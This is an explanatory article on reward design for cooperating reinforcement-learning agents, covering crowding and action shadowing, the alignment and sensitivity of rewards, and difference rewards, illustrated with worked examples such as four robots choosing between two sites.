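# Difference rewards and satisficing rewards for cooperating learning agents

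## How agents that learn from their own rewards get in each other's way

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs or robots learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment. Each learner adjusts its behaviour according to a number, its reward, and someone has to decide how to compute it. The group often does badly when each learner is rewarded for what it gets done itself, which is the obvious choice. Each learner does as well as it can by its own reward, but the learners crowd or block one another or duplicate work.

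Researchers have proposed two changes to the reward to address this problem. A difference reward gives each learner the amount the group gains from its presence. A satisficing reward stops rising once a learner's result is good enough, and it subtracts a penalty for hindering others. Both are easier to understand after seeing how learners get in each other's way and how much of the harm comes from the reward.

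### Learning from a reward

In this field, an agent is anything that picks actions and receives rewards, such as a network router, a delivery robot or a player in a simulated game. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The reward measures only how satisfactory the action was, not which action would have been best, so the agent has to find better actions by trying them (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023, *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*). It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state.

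Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, one for each action in each state. After every try it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it has just received. For a task with a single state, which is all this section needs, Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, write the rule as

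Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ (r − Q(a))

where a is the action, r the reward and λ a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimate stands at 2, the reward is 3 and λ is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.1. (With several states the rule also adds the discounted value of wherever the action leads, so that an action with a good immediate reward and a poor aftermath gets a low estimate.) The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it has to keep trying the others now and then, or it would never find out that a neglected action was better.

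A Q-value is roughly a running average of the rewards an action has brought in. This works for a single agent in a stable environment, where Q-learning provably finds the best policy under mild conditions. With several agents, each reward depends on the joint action, the combination of all the agents' choices, and the other agents keep changing theirs. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call this non-stationarity, meaning that when one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others. The single-agent proof no longer applies because it assumes a stable environment.

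Learning can still settle, usually at an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. But an equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose two agents each have two actions, and both receive 10 if they both play the first, 5 if they both play the second, and 0 if they mismatch. Both matching pairs are equilibria, since an agent that switches alone gets 0. Claus and Boutilier proved that Q-learners with identical rewards in a repeated game will almost surely settle at some equilibrium if their experimentation fades in the right way. The proof doesn't guarantee that they settle at the better one.

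The system objective, written G, measures how well the group performs as a whole, for example by the packets a network delivers or the waste a team of robots clears. The designer cares about G, but the agents respond only to their rewards. A local reward counts only what the agent itself obtains. In the waste example of Chaput and colleagues, it is the number of items that the robot took to the bin. An idle robot earns nothing under this reward, but a robot can raise its count by taking items from another robot. A team reward gives every agent the full value of G, so a robot gains nothing by stealing. However, a robot that does nothing useful still collects the same reward as the rest and has little reason to change. Choosing between these rewards means trading alignment (whether raising the reward also raises G) against sensitivity (how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own action),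 and a good reward needs some of both.

### Crowding, duplicated work and blocking

Hindrance, or anti-cooperative behaviour, is an action that raises an agent's own reward but lowers the reward of the other agents or of the system. It takes several forms, not all of which show up in the rewards in the same way.

Crowding is the best-studied form of this interference. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each pick one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors adds y·exp(−y/6) to G, which is highest at six visitors and small when the bar is nearly empty or packed. The local reward divides a night's value equally among its visitors. Each visitor therefore gets exp(−y/6), which falls as the bar fills, so every agent does best on the emptiest night. The agents end up spread evenly, 24 to a night,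 which is four times the ideal number, and none can gain by switching. For the same problem, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports an average weekly value of 3.25 for this even spread and 13.05 for the best arrangement, which has six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. The seventh night adds almost nothing to G, and under the local reward no agent would stay there.

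Agents can duplicate each other's work even when there is no congestion. One application Wolpert and colleagues had in mind was planetary exploration vehicles, with G measuring the scientific data that the whole fleet collects. Suppose two vehicles each have time to photograph one rock before dark. One rock is worth 5 and the other 3, and a second picture of the same rock adds nothing. If each vehicle's local reward is the full value of the rock it photographs, both go to the better rock and G is 5, when splitting up would have given 8. Each vehicle receives 5 whether or not the other photographs the same rock, so neither reward reflects the waste. In the bar problem, by contrast, a crowded night lowers the agents' rewards. Wolpert and colleagues tested a related situation, in which "follower" agents copy "leaders" and an action that benefits one agent does harm once others imitate it.

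Chaput and colleagues illustrate blocking with the example of a narrow bridge. Two agents reach it at the same moment, and each has to cross to do its task. Letting the other go first would lower an agent's own reward, so neither gives way and neither crosses. Unlike the two vehicles, these agents also end up with less reward themselves.

### How a designer creates conflict in a team

Agents on a team with one designer can hinder each other, just as agents with different owners can. Du and colleagues classify multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards relate. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive games, which lie in between, agents have individual rewards that partly agree.

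Their example is a football team. If the players care only about winning, a player passes whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also gets a bonus for scoring personally, the game becomes mixed-motive, and the same player may shoot instead. This bonus still roughly matches the team's interest. But if the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, what is best for each player conflicts with what is best for the team, and the game becomes a social dilemma. All three versions have the same rules and differ only in the players' rewards.

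The designer of a robot team controls all of the robots' rewards. Wolpert and colleagues contrast antitrust regulators, who have to add penalties to interests that people already have, with the designer of artificial agents, who creates those interests from scratch. Why, then, would a designer give agents interests that conflict?

Designers use local rewards partly for convenience. Somebody has to compute the team reward, G, centrally and send it to every agent, and individual rewards are easier to learn from. Like the goal bonus, a local reward looks like a reasonable stand-in for what the designer wants, but a stand-in can be close to G and still fail badly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each supply one part of a service, at a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so G is the lower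 of the two levels. Each agent's reward is G plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if the two tied.

At 7 and 7, both agents receive 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves the other with 6. The other agent's best reply is to drop to 5, for 9. The agents keep undercutting each other in this way until both reach 0, where each receives 2 and the service is worthless. This is the game's only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms, including Q-learning with random exploration, would converge to it. They describe the agents as almost perfectly aligned with the designer's goal. That description seems to fit better when the scale has many more levels than 7. The same collapse still happens, and the bonus of 4 can be as small a fraction of the scale as one likes.

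*Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (Fulda and Ventura, 2007) defines a system as cooperative if any joint action that is best for one agent is best for all of them. The agents' rewards may differ, as long as they are highest for the same joint actions. The service game doesn't meet this definition, because one agent's reward is highest when it plays 6 and the other plays 7, and the other agent's reward is highest when the roles are reversed.

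### Four robots and two sites

The same failure occurs in an example small enough to check by hand. Four robots each choose between site A and site B. If x robots go to A, the site yields x(5 − x) in total and they share it equally, so each gets 5 − x, which falls as the site gets more crowded. Each robot at B gets 0.9, however many go there. G is the total yield from both sites, and a robot's local reward is what that robot gets.

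| Robots at A | Each robot at A gets | Each robot at B gets | System total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 4 |

When all four robots are at B, each gets 0.9 and G is 3.6. The first robot to move to A gets 4, and G rises to 6.7. The second robot to move gets 3 and lowers the first robot's reward from 4 to 3, but G still rises to 7.8, the highest value the four can reach.

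With two robots at A, a robot at B would get 2 by joining them, so under the local reward it moves and gains 1.1. The two robots already at A lose 1 each, and G falls by 0.9, to 6.9. The last robot now gets 0.9 at B and would get 1 at A, so it moves too. It gains 0.1, the other three lose 1 each, and G falls by 2.9, to 4.

The order of the moves makes no difference, because A yields a robot at least 1 whatever the other three do, while B yields 0.9. All four robots at A is therefore the only equilibrium, and Q-learning finds it easily. While the other three robots still choose between A and B at random with equal probability, an average of 1.5 of them are at A, so a robot's estimate for A moves towards 2.5, compared with 0.9 for B. As the others shift to A, the estimate falls towards 1, but never below 0.9.

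Each robot has correctly learned its best reply to the others, yet the system gets 4 when 7.8 was possible. By Fulda and Ventura's test, the local reward keeps the robots from being a team, because each robot's reward peaks at 4 when it is alone at A, and they cannot all be alone there. In the best arrangement, two robots get 3 each, but the two at B get 0.9 each, slightly less than the 1 they get in the crowd. All four would come out ahead only if they took turns, for an average of 1.95 each.

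### Action shadowing

A better reward would fix the four robots, but some teams fail for other reasons. Fulda and Ventura distinguished three causes of poor results among cooperating Q-learners. An agent may not learn its best reply to the others. When several joint plans are equally good, the agents may each carry out their part of a different one. The third cause is action shadowing, in which an agent rejects an action that the best joint plan needs, because another action looks better to it. They proved that a cooperative system free of all three problems performs optimally.

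Action shadowing occurs because an agent's reward depends on the joint action, but a plain Q-learner credits it to its own action alone. The learner therefore averages good and bad results that differ only in what the partner did. An action that is excellent or terrible depending on the partner's action then looks mediocre or worse.

The standard demonstration is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown in the table, so this is a pure team reward.

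| | Agent 1 plays u1 | Agent 1 plays u2 | Agent 1 plays u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays u1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays u2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays u3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work through a case in which both agents begin by choosing actions at random. Agent 1's average reward for u1 is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, compared with about −7.7 for u2 and 3.7 for u3. Agent 2's averages are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore turn to u3 and away from u1, the only action that could have earned them 11. They are then unlikely to return to u1, because it earns 0 against a partner who plays u3.

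Where the agents go next depends on the algorithm. In Claus and Boutilier's runs, agent 2 eventually found that u2 earned 6 against agent 1's u3. Agent 1 then switched to u2 as well, and the pair stayed there with a reward of 7. The agents that Lyu and colleagues trained, over 50 runs per method, converged to u3 and a reward of 5. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this pattern relative overgeneralisation, a type of action shadowing in which agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more on average against an arbitrary partner.

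The four robots fail for a different reason than the agents in the climbing game. For each robot, A beats B whatever the others do, and Fulda and Ventura note that agents with such a dominant action cannot suffer action shadowing. The robots still fail because of their reward. In the climbing game, each agent's reward is exactly G, so no agent can gain at the system's expense, but the pair still misses the best plan.

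Claus and Boutilier found that agents did not do much better when they observed their partner's actions and kept a separate estimate for every combination. Such an agent still chooses only its own action, and it weights the combinations by how often the partner plays each part, which gives nearly the same average. Many current methods use a centralised critic, a component that scores the combination of all the agents' actions during training. Lyu and colleagues proved that, when the critics are accurate and use the agents' full histories, an agent's expected policy update is the same with a centralised critic as with one that uses only that agent's own information. The centralised critic can represent the reward of 11, but each agent's update averages it with the rewards for other combinations. A single controller that chose both actions always found the 11.

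A different learning rule does help. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a 25-round version of the climbing game as a test, and Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tried an "optimistic" update on it in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023). Their agents ignore any result worse than they currently expect, because their partner may have caused it. Three standard methods scored 175, 175 and 150, or 7, 7 and 6 per round. The optimistic agents scored 275, or 11 in every round.

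The same experiments included the penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, which has two joint plans worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty k when the agents aim for different plans worth 10. Against a partner that acts at random, an action that aims for 10 averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so shadowing should set in once k drops below −8. The results fit this prediction. With no penalty, every method scored the maximum of 250. With penalties from −25 to −100, the standard methods all fell to 50, which is what the safe plan earns if played every round, while the optimistic agents stayed at 250. All the methods faced the same payoffs, so the difference came from the learning rule.

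When rewards are partly random, an optimistic agent, which gives little weight to its bad results, can mistake a lucky reward for a good action. Zhao and colleagues concede that their method can then settle on a poor plan. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes another change to the learning rule, includes the climbing game as a hard case because many algorithms still fail to settle on the actions that earn the reward of 11.

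## What a good individual reward must do

A better learning rule is enough for the pair in the climbing game but not for the four robots. Their designer has to change the reward, and so needs a way to tell a good reward from a bad one. In work done mainly at NASA's Ames Research Center, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino turned alignment and sensitivity into two tests that a designer can calculate. In their early papers, they call these properties factoredness and learnability.

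### Alignment

Start from any joint action z and change what one agent, agent i, does. Call the result z′. The agent's reward, gᵢ, may rise, fall or stay the same, and so may G. Alignment is the share of all such changes in which gᵢ and G do not move in opposite directions:

alignment of gᵢ = (number of pairs z, z′ with [gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] ≥ 0) ÷ (number of all pairs z, z′)

The two brackets are the change in the agent's reward and the change in G. Their product is negative only when one rises and the other falls, so the formula counts every other change.

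The team reward always scores 1 because it sets gᵢ equal to G. The four robots' local reward scores much lower. The table shows what happens when one robot moves from B to A, depending on where the other three are.

| Other robots at A | Number of ways this can happen | Change in the robot's local reward | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| 1 | 3 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
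| 3 | 1 | +0.1 | −2.9 |

The other three robots can arrange themselves in eight ways, and in four of them the robot's local reward rises when it moves from B to A, even though G falls. Moving back from A to B reverses the sign of both changes and gives the same count, so the local reward's alignment is 0.5. The worst of these four moves from B to A is the one in the bottom row, which empties site B.

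Wolpert and Tumer set a stricter standard in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. They call a system factored only if, for every agent and every such change, the agent's reward rises exactly when G rises. At an equilibrium of a factored system, no agent can raise G by changing its own action alone. The robots crowded at A fail this condition, since G would rise by 2.9 if any one of them left.

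The share formula is more lenient because it penalises only opposite movements. A reward fixed at zero would score a perfect 1, though no agent could learn from it.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity compares two effects on the agent's reward:

sensitivity of gᵢ at z = E|gᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ)| ÷ E|gᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ′)|

zᵢ is agent i's own action, and z₋ᵢ is the actions of all the others. A prime marks a replacement drawn at random, the vertical bars denote absolute value, and E is the average over the random draws. The numerator is the average size of the change in the reward when only agent i's action is replaced, and the denominator is the average size of the change when only the others' actions are replaced. For actions that vary continuously, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, instead use gradients, dividing the steepness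 of the reward in the agent's own action by its steepness in everyone else's.

In the four-robot example, suppose each replacement choice is a coin flip between the two sites. Redrawing a robot's own choice changes its team reward by an average of 0.75 over all 16 joint actions, while redrawing the other three robots' choices changes it by an average of 1.14. The sensitivity is the first average divided by the second, or about 0.66. For the local reward, the averages are 0.80 and 0.47, so the sensitivity is about 1.7.

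A robot that stays at B receives a team reward of 3.6, 6.7, 7.8 or 6.9, depending on whether none, one, two or three of the others are at A. Its local reward is 0.9 in every case. Because the others' positions don't affect the local reward, the denominator is zero and the sensitivity is infinite.

Tumer and colleagues note that a system generally cannot both be factored and have infinite sensitivity for all its agents. In the robot example, infinite sensitivity would mean that each robot's reward depended only on its own choice, so it would favour the same site whatever the others did. But G is higher with the robot at A if at most one other robot is there, and higher with it at B otherwise. No fixed preference can match both cases, so a fully aligned reward has to depend partly on what the other agents do.

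### Why the team reward gets noisier as the team grows

If G is the sum of n independent contributions, one per agent, each with variance σ², then the variance of G is nσ², and each agent's action accounts for 1/n of it. That share is 25% with four agents and 1% with a hundred.

An agent comparing two actions has to try each one often enough to average out the variance caused by the other agents, (n − 1)σ². Averaging over m tries divides this variance by m, so the number of tries has to grow in proportion to n − 1. Going from 4 agents to 100 multiplies the number of tries by 33. Sensitivity falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n − 1), because independent changes by the other agents partly cancel. Tumer and colleagues compare the team reward to stock options, which tie an employee's pay to the whole company's success. In a large company, each employee has a hard time seeing how their work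 affects the share price.

Measurements on current methods agree fairly well with this argument. Many of these methods use policy gradients, which means they estimate from sampled tries in which direction to shift an agent's action probabilities. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the variance of this estimate in a one-step game where each agent assigns a unit of demand to one of several resources and all share the cost of congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. This 640-fold increase for 300 times the agents is a little steeper than the simple argument predicts.

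The argument assumes that contributions add up, and the problem is worse when they don't. If a team earns a reward only when every agent picks the right one of two actions, an agent's choice matters only when all the others have picked correctly. When n agents choose at random, this happens on average once in 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative task with two actions per agent, in which the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient estimate also falls in this task, but the gradient shrinks relative to the noise, so low variance alone doesn't show that a reward is good.

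Tumer and colleagues had simulated rovers collect tokens of different values on a grid. With 10 rovers on 100 squares, those trained on the local reward did worse than rovers moving at random, because they all chased the most valuable tokens. Those trained on the team reward did better but learned slowly. Both rewards worked acceptably in very small teams, where the rovers seldom competed and the team total had little noise. The team reward fell behind as the number of rovers grew towards 100.

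### Screening rewards before training

Both scores depend only on the task and the reward, so a designer can calculate them before any agent has learned anything. Agogino and Tumer did this in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Domains* (2008). They sampled situations in a simulated rover task, changed either one rover's part or everyone else's in each, and recorded how the reward and G responded. They then plotted alignment and sensitivity across the situations a rover could be in. The plots show where a reward goes wrong, which a single average would hide. The team reward was aligned everywhere but hard to learn from. A reward for the rover's own observations was easy to learn from but lost its alignment where rovers competed for the same targets. In the harder of their two test domains, finding good rewards this way was about a hundred times faster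 than running full training.

The table of the four robots' moves is a small map of the same sort, with the number of robots already at A as its only coordinate. The local reward's score of 0.5 is an average that weights all arrangements of the other robots equally, but learners encounter some arrangements more often than others. Once three robots have settled at A, the fourth is always in the bottom row, where the alignment is 0. A designer who averages over random situations may therefore miss poor alignment in the situations that training leads to.

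### Are the two properties enough?

The best controlled evidence comes from teams of language models. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) studied systems in which several agents each propose an answer, a router picks one, and only the picked answer receives a grade. Giving every agent the grade is a team reward. Rewarding only the agent whose answer was picked is much like a local reward, and it also encourages agents to get picked over better ones. In eight small systems where they could calculate the updates exactly, agents trained on the winner-only reward ended up performing worse than those trained on the team reward every time. When two rewards both pushed towards a higher G on average, agents learned faster with the less noisy one in 36 of 40 comparisons. Both properties therefore matter in the expected direction.

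A less noisy reward helps more when the team reward is very noisy. With three agents answering school mathematics problems, the team reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as one of Ben-Gal and Tong's alternative signals, and training showed no benefit from using that signal instead. With nine agents, they used a related signal that had about a tenth of the team reward's noise for one group of agents. This signal beat the team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of the 10 agents trained on the team reward ended clearly worse than they started, while none of those trained on the less noisy signal did.

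However, alignment close to 1 guarantees much less than alignment of exactly 1. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's two-part service, each agent earns a bonus for supplying the lower quality. On the original quality scale from 0 to 7, 76% of single-agent changes are aligned. On a scale from 0 to 100 with the same bonuses, 97% are aligned, but the only equilibrium is still a worthless service at quality 0. The misaligned 3% include each agent's best reply, which is to undercut its partner by one level. Learners look for their best reply, so a few misaligned changes can ruin the outcome if they are best replies.

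Sensitivity has a similar gap, because the noise in learning also depends on the learning rule and the stage of training. One of Ben-Gal and Tong's signals had 73% of the team reward's noise under a plain update, but 1.92 times the team reward's noise under GRPO, a common training method that rescales each group of rewards. Another signal was 1.9 times as noisy as the team reward early in training and 15 times as noisy at the end, an increase that a score computed before training would not have shown. The noise grew because the signal divides by the router's probability of picking each agent, and some of these probabilities become tiny as the router's choices concentrate on other agents.

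Neither test covers exploration. In Wolpert and Tumer's runs of the bar problem with 60 agents, a setting called temperature controlled how often an agent tried actions that looked worse. The team reward's best temperature was about ten times that of the three other rewards they tried, and the team reward worked well only in a narrow range around it. A designer who compared all the rewards at one temperature could easily have ranked them by how well they suited that temperature.

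Even a fully aligned reward can leave a team at a poor equilibrium. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* allows for this in the central equation of its theory, which splits the chance of a high G into three parts: how well the agents do by their own rewards, how closely this matches doing well by G, and how good G is at the points where no agent can improve it alone. Sensitivity and alignment address the first two parts but not the third. In the climbing game, for example, the team reward has an alignment of 1, yet there is an equilibrium worth 7 as well as one worth 11. The four robots, by contrast, have six equally good equilibria under the team reward, one for each choice of two robots to send to A. Each is worth 7.8, but the robots still have to end up at the same one.

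Delayed effects can make a harmful action look aligned. Tumer and colleagues describe two agents in a row of six squares, with two moves each. Agent 2 can take a token worth 10 in one move to the left, or a token worth 5 in two moves to the right. Agent 1 can reach only the token worth 10, and needs both its moves to get there. If agent 2 goes left, the team collects 10 on the first move and nothing on the second. If agent 2 goes right, the team collects nothing on the first move and 15 on the second. Going left therefore raises both agent 2's reward and the team's total by 10 on the first move, but leaves the team with 5 less over the whole episode. A designer can avoid this mistake by comparing whole sequences of actions, but the number of sequences grows quickly. A single agent with four possible moves and ten steps has about a million.

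## Difference rewards: paying each agent its marginal contribution

The team reward is fully aligned but noisy, because most of the variation in G comes from the other agents. A difference reward keeps G but subtracts something the agent cannot influence. For agent i it is

Dᵢ(z) = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)

G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) is the actual value of the system objective. G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ) is the value it would have if agent i took its default action, cᵢ, and all the other agents did the same things as before. The designer picks the default in advance. It can be one of the agent's ordinary actions or stand for the agent's absence. With absence as the default, D is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount the system gains from having it there.

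### Why the reward is aligned

Suppose agent i switches from zᵢ to zᵢ′ while everyone else carries on as before. The subtracted term doesn't contain agent i's action, so it is the same before and after the switch and cancels:

Dᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ) = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ)

Any change by one agent therefore changes G and that agent's D by the same amount, whatever the default is. Alignment requires only that the two change in the same direction.

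The alignment comes from G, not from the subtraction. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) applies the same operation to other rewards, subtracting what the agent would have received for doing nothing, and notes that each agent's best reply stays the same. A reward with bad best replies therefore still has them after the subtraction. For example, the four robots' local reward is 0 for an absent robot, so the subtraction would change nothing and all four would still crowd into site A.

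### The four robots under a difference reward

With absence as the default, a robot's reward is the total yield with it minus the total yield without it. Site A yields x(5 − x) with x robots and would yield (x − 1)(6 − x) with one fewer, so each robot there receives 6 − 2x. A robot at B adds 0.9 and doesn't affect the others, so it always receives 0.9.

| Robots at A | D for each robot at A | D for each robot at B | Sum of the four D | G |
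|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | −2 | – | −8 | 4 |

The local reward leaves all four robots at A. Under D, each of them receives −2 at A but would receive 0.9 at B, so one moves, and G rises from 4 to 6.9. The remaining three each receive 0, so another moves, and G rises to 7.8. The last two at A receive 2 each and stay. The robots at B also stay, because one that moved to A would receive 0. If A starts empty, the first robot to arrive receives 4 and the second receives 2, and no other robot has a reason to come. Two robots at each site is the only stable split, and it has the highest G.

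The robots' rewards still conflict. When a second robot joins the first at A, its D rises from 0.9 to 2, and the first robot's D falls from 4 to 2. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, explicitly say that alignment allows one agent's gain to reduce the others' rewards by any amount, as long as G doesn't fall.

D also discourages duplicated work. When both exploration vehicles photograph the rock worth 5, each has a D of 0, because the system would still have a picture of the rock without that vehicle's copy. A vehicle that switches to the other rock receives 3. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for such tasks: when G is the total value of the items the group has collected, an agent's marginal contribution is the value of the items that it alone has collected.

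### Own yield minus harm to others

In many systems G is simply the sum of what the individual agents obtain. Write yⱼ for agent j's yield and take absence as the default again. Then D splits into two parts:

Dᵢ(z) = yᵢ(z) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ [yⱼ(z without i) − yⱼ(z)]

The yield yᵢ is the local reward. The sum is the total yield the other agents lose because agent i is there. When four robots are at A, each obtains 1. If one of them were absent, the other three would obtain 2 each, so that robot's presence reduces their total yield by 3, and its D is 1 − 3 = −2. If an agent helps the others, the sum is negative and D is higher than the agent's own yield.

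The second part is what economists call a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the classic traffic example, in which drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road whose travel time in hours equals the share of the traffic on it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it, and everybody needs an hour. Suppose each driver on that road is also charged for the delay they cause the others, which is x hours when a share x of the traffic is there. Travel time and charge then add up to 2x hours, the traffic splits evenly, and the average travel time drops to 45 minutes. D includes such a toll in each agent's reward, and the toll adjusts to the current congestion.

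### The potential game

Game theorists have a name for the situation that D creates. In an exact potential game, a single function of the joint action, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. The equation in the alignment proof says that D makes G the potential. (Potential-based reward shaping, a common way of adding hints to a reward, uses a different function, one defined on states of the environment.)

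Every move that raises an agent's D raises G by the same amount, so agents that improve their rewards one at a time never return to an earlier joint action. Since there are only finitely many joint actions, the agents must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The best joint action is always an equilibrium, since no change can raise G from there. Garrido-Merchán proves that D and the team reward have the same equilibria and the same improving moves from every joint action.

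That also means D has the same poor equilibria as the team reward. In the climbing game, the pair of actions worth 7 is as stable under D as under the team reward. *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (2013) acknowledges that the agents may settle at only a local optimum. It credits Arslan and colleagues with using D in 2006 to recast distributed optimisation tasks as potential games. Progress is also guaranteed only when agents move one at a time. If all four robots left A at once because each was receiving −2, G would fall from 4 to 3.6.

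D has the same equilibria and improving moves as the team reward, G, but it can help agents learn by reducing noise. Piliouras and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if each agent's payoffs differ only by a term that its own action doesn't affect, which is how D differs from G. Such games produce identical paths under the replicator dynamic, an idealised model in which learners respond continuously to the expected payoff of each action. A learner that knew its expected rewards would gain nothing from D. Real learners have to estimate them from samples, and the subtraction in D can make those samples much less noisy.

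A larger version of the robot example shows how much noise D can remove. Suppose forty robots work in ten separate groups of four, each group with its own sites A and B, and G is the total over all the groups. If one robot's choice is fixed and the other 39 flip coins, the variance of the team reward is about 15, and nine tenths of it comes from the other nine groups. Those groups add the same amount to both terms of D, so they cancel, and the variance of D averages 1.5. For a single group of four, however, the variance of the team reward is also about 1.5. With absence as the default, D removes only the noise from agents that have nothing to do with the robot's choice, and a small, tightly coupled team has no such agents.

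### Wolpert and Tumer's work on collective intelligence

Wolpert and Tumer set out the theory in 1999, in a programme they called collective intelligence. They wanted to set the rewards of a large number of learners so that G ends up high, without modelling the system in detail. They settled on alignment in its strict form, which is a condition about changes by one agent at a time. They had considered and rejected the requirement that G never falls when a change leaves every agent at least as well off. Even rush-hour traffic meets that requirement if G is the sum of the drivers' own rewards, and so do the four robots under the local reward. Each driver chooses only its own action, so none can choose a change that improves things for everybody.

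They then proved that a reward is fully aligned exactly when it is an increasing function of G. The function's shape may depend on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own. The team reward is the simplest example. D is another, and it subtracts from G the value G would have if the agent's action were replaced.

Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero is shown what his town would have been like had he never been born. In the film the town's whole history changes without him, while Wolpert and Tumer leave the other agents' recorded actions alone and recalculate only G. They insist that the altered record needn't be a history that could have happened, and nobody has to work out how the system would have evolved. A designer who knows the formula for G and has a record of what the agents did can therefore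 calculate D without a model of the environment.

The subtracted term is harder to define when agents act over time. Suppose robot 2 decides where to go on Tuesday after seeing where robot 1 went on Monday. If the designer replaces only robot 1's own actions in the record, the subtracted term still includes robot 2's Tuesday choice, which depends on what robot 1 did, so the cancellation in the proof fails. The 1999 definition therefore replaces everything that the agent's action affects, including the later behaviour of other agents. Wolpert and Tumer call this the agent's effect set. In practice the designer often has to guess the effect set, as Wolpert and Tumer did in advance for simulated network routers.

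At this stage they set the default to zero for simplicity, while noting that another value might make the reward easier to learn from. They took up the question in 2001. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, went back to the bar problem. Let φ(y) be what a night with y visitors is worth to the system. Suppose x₁ other agents attend on night 1 and x₂ on night 2. Choosing night 1 over night 2 changes G by

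[φ(x₁ + 1) − φ(x₁)] − [φ(x₂ + 1) − φ(x₂)]

and it changes D by the same expression, because the default appears in D for both nights and drops out. The default can even be an impossible action.

In the 168-agent version of this problem, the best arrangement, with 132 agents on one night and six on each of the others, is also an equilibrium under D. With absence as the default, an agent on the crowded night receives almost exactly 0. If it moved to a night with six visitors, it would receive φ(7) − φ(6), which is about −0.03, so it stays. Each of the six visitors receives about 0.03 and stays as well. The even spread of 24 agents a night, which agents reach under the local reward, is not an equilibrium under D.

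### What the choice of default changes

Changing the default changes the rewards an agent receives, but not how much it gains or loses by switching from one action to another. If the robots' default is going to B, a robot at B receives 0, and a robot at A receives 3.1, 1.1, −0.9 or −2.9, depending on how many others are there. Each of these rewards is 0.9 lower than when the default is being absent. If the default is going to A, a robot at A always receives 0, and only the reward at B varies with what the others do.

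The default does affect what an agent has to know. Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults in the bar problem:

| Default | What it stands for | Attendance figures the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Staying at home | The night it attended |
| Ones | Attending on all seven nights | The other six nights |
| Average | Attending a little on every night | All seven nights |

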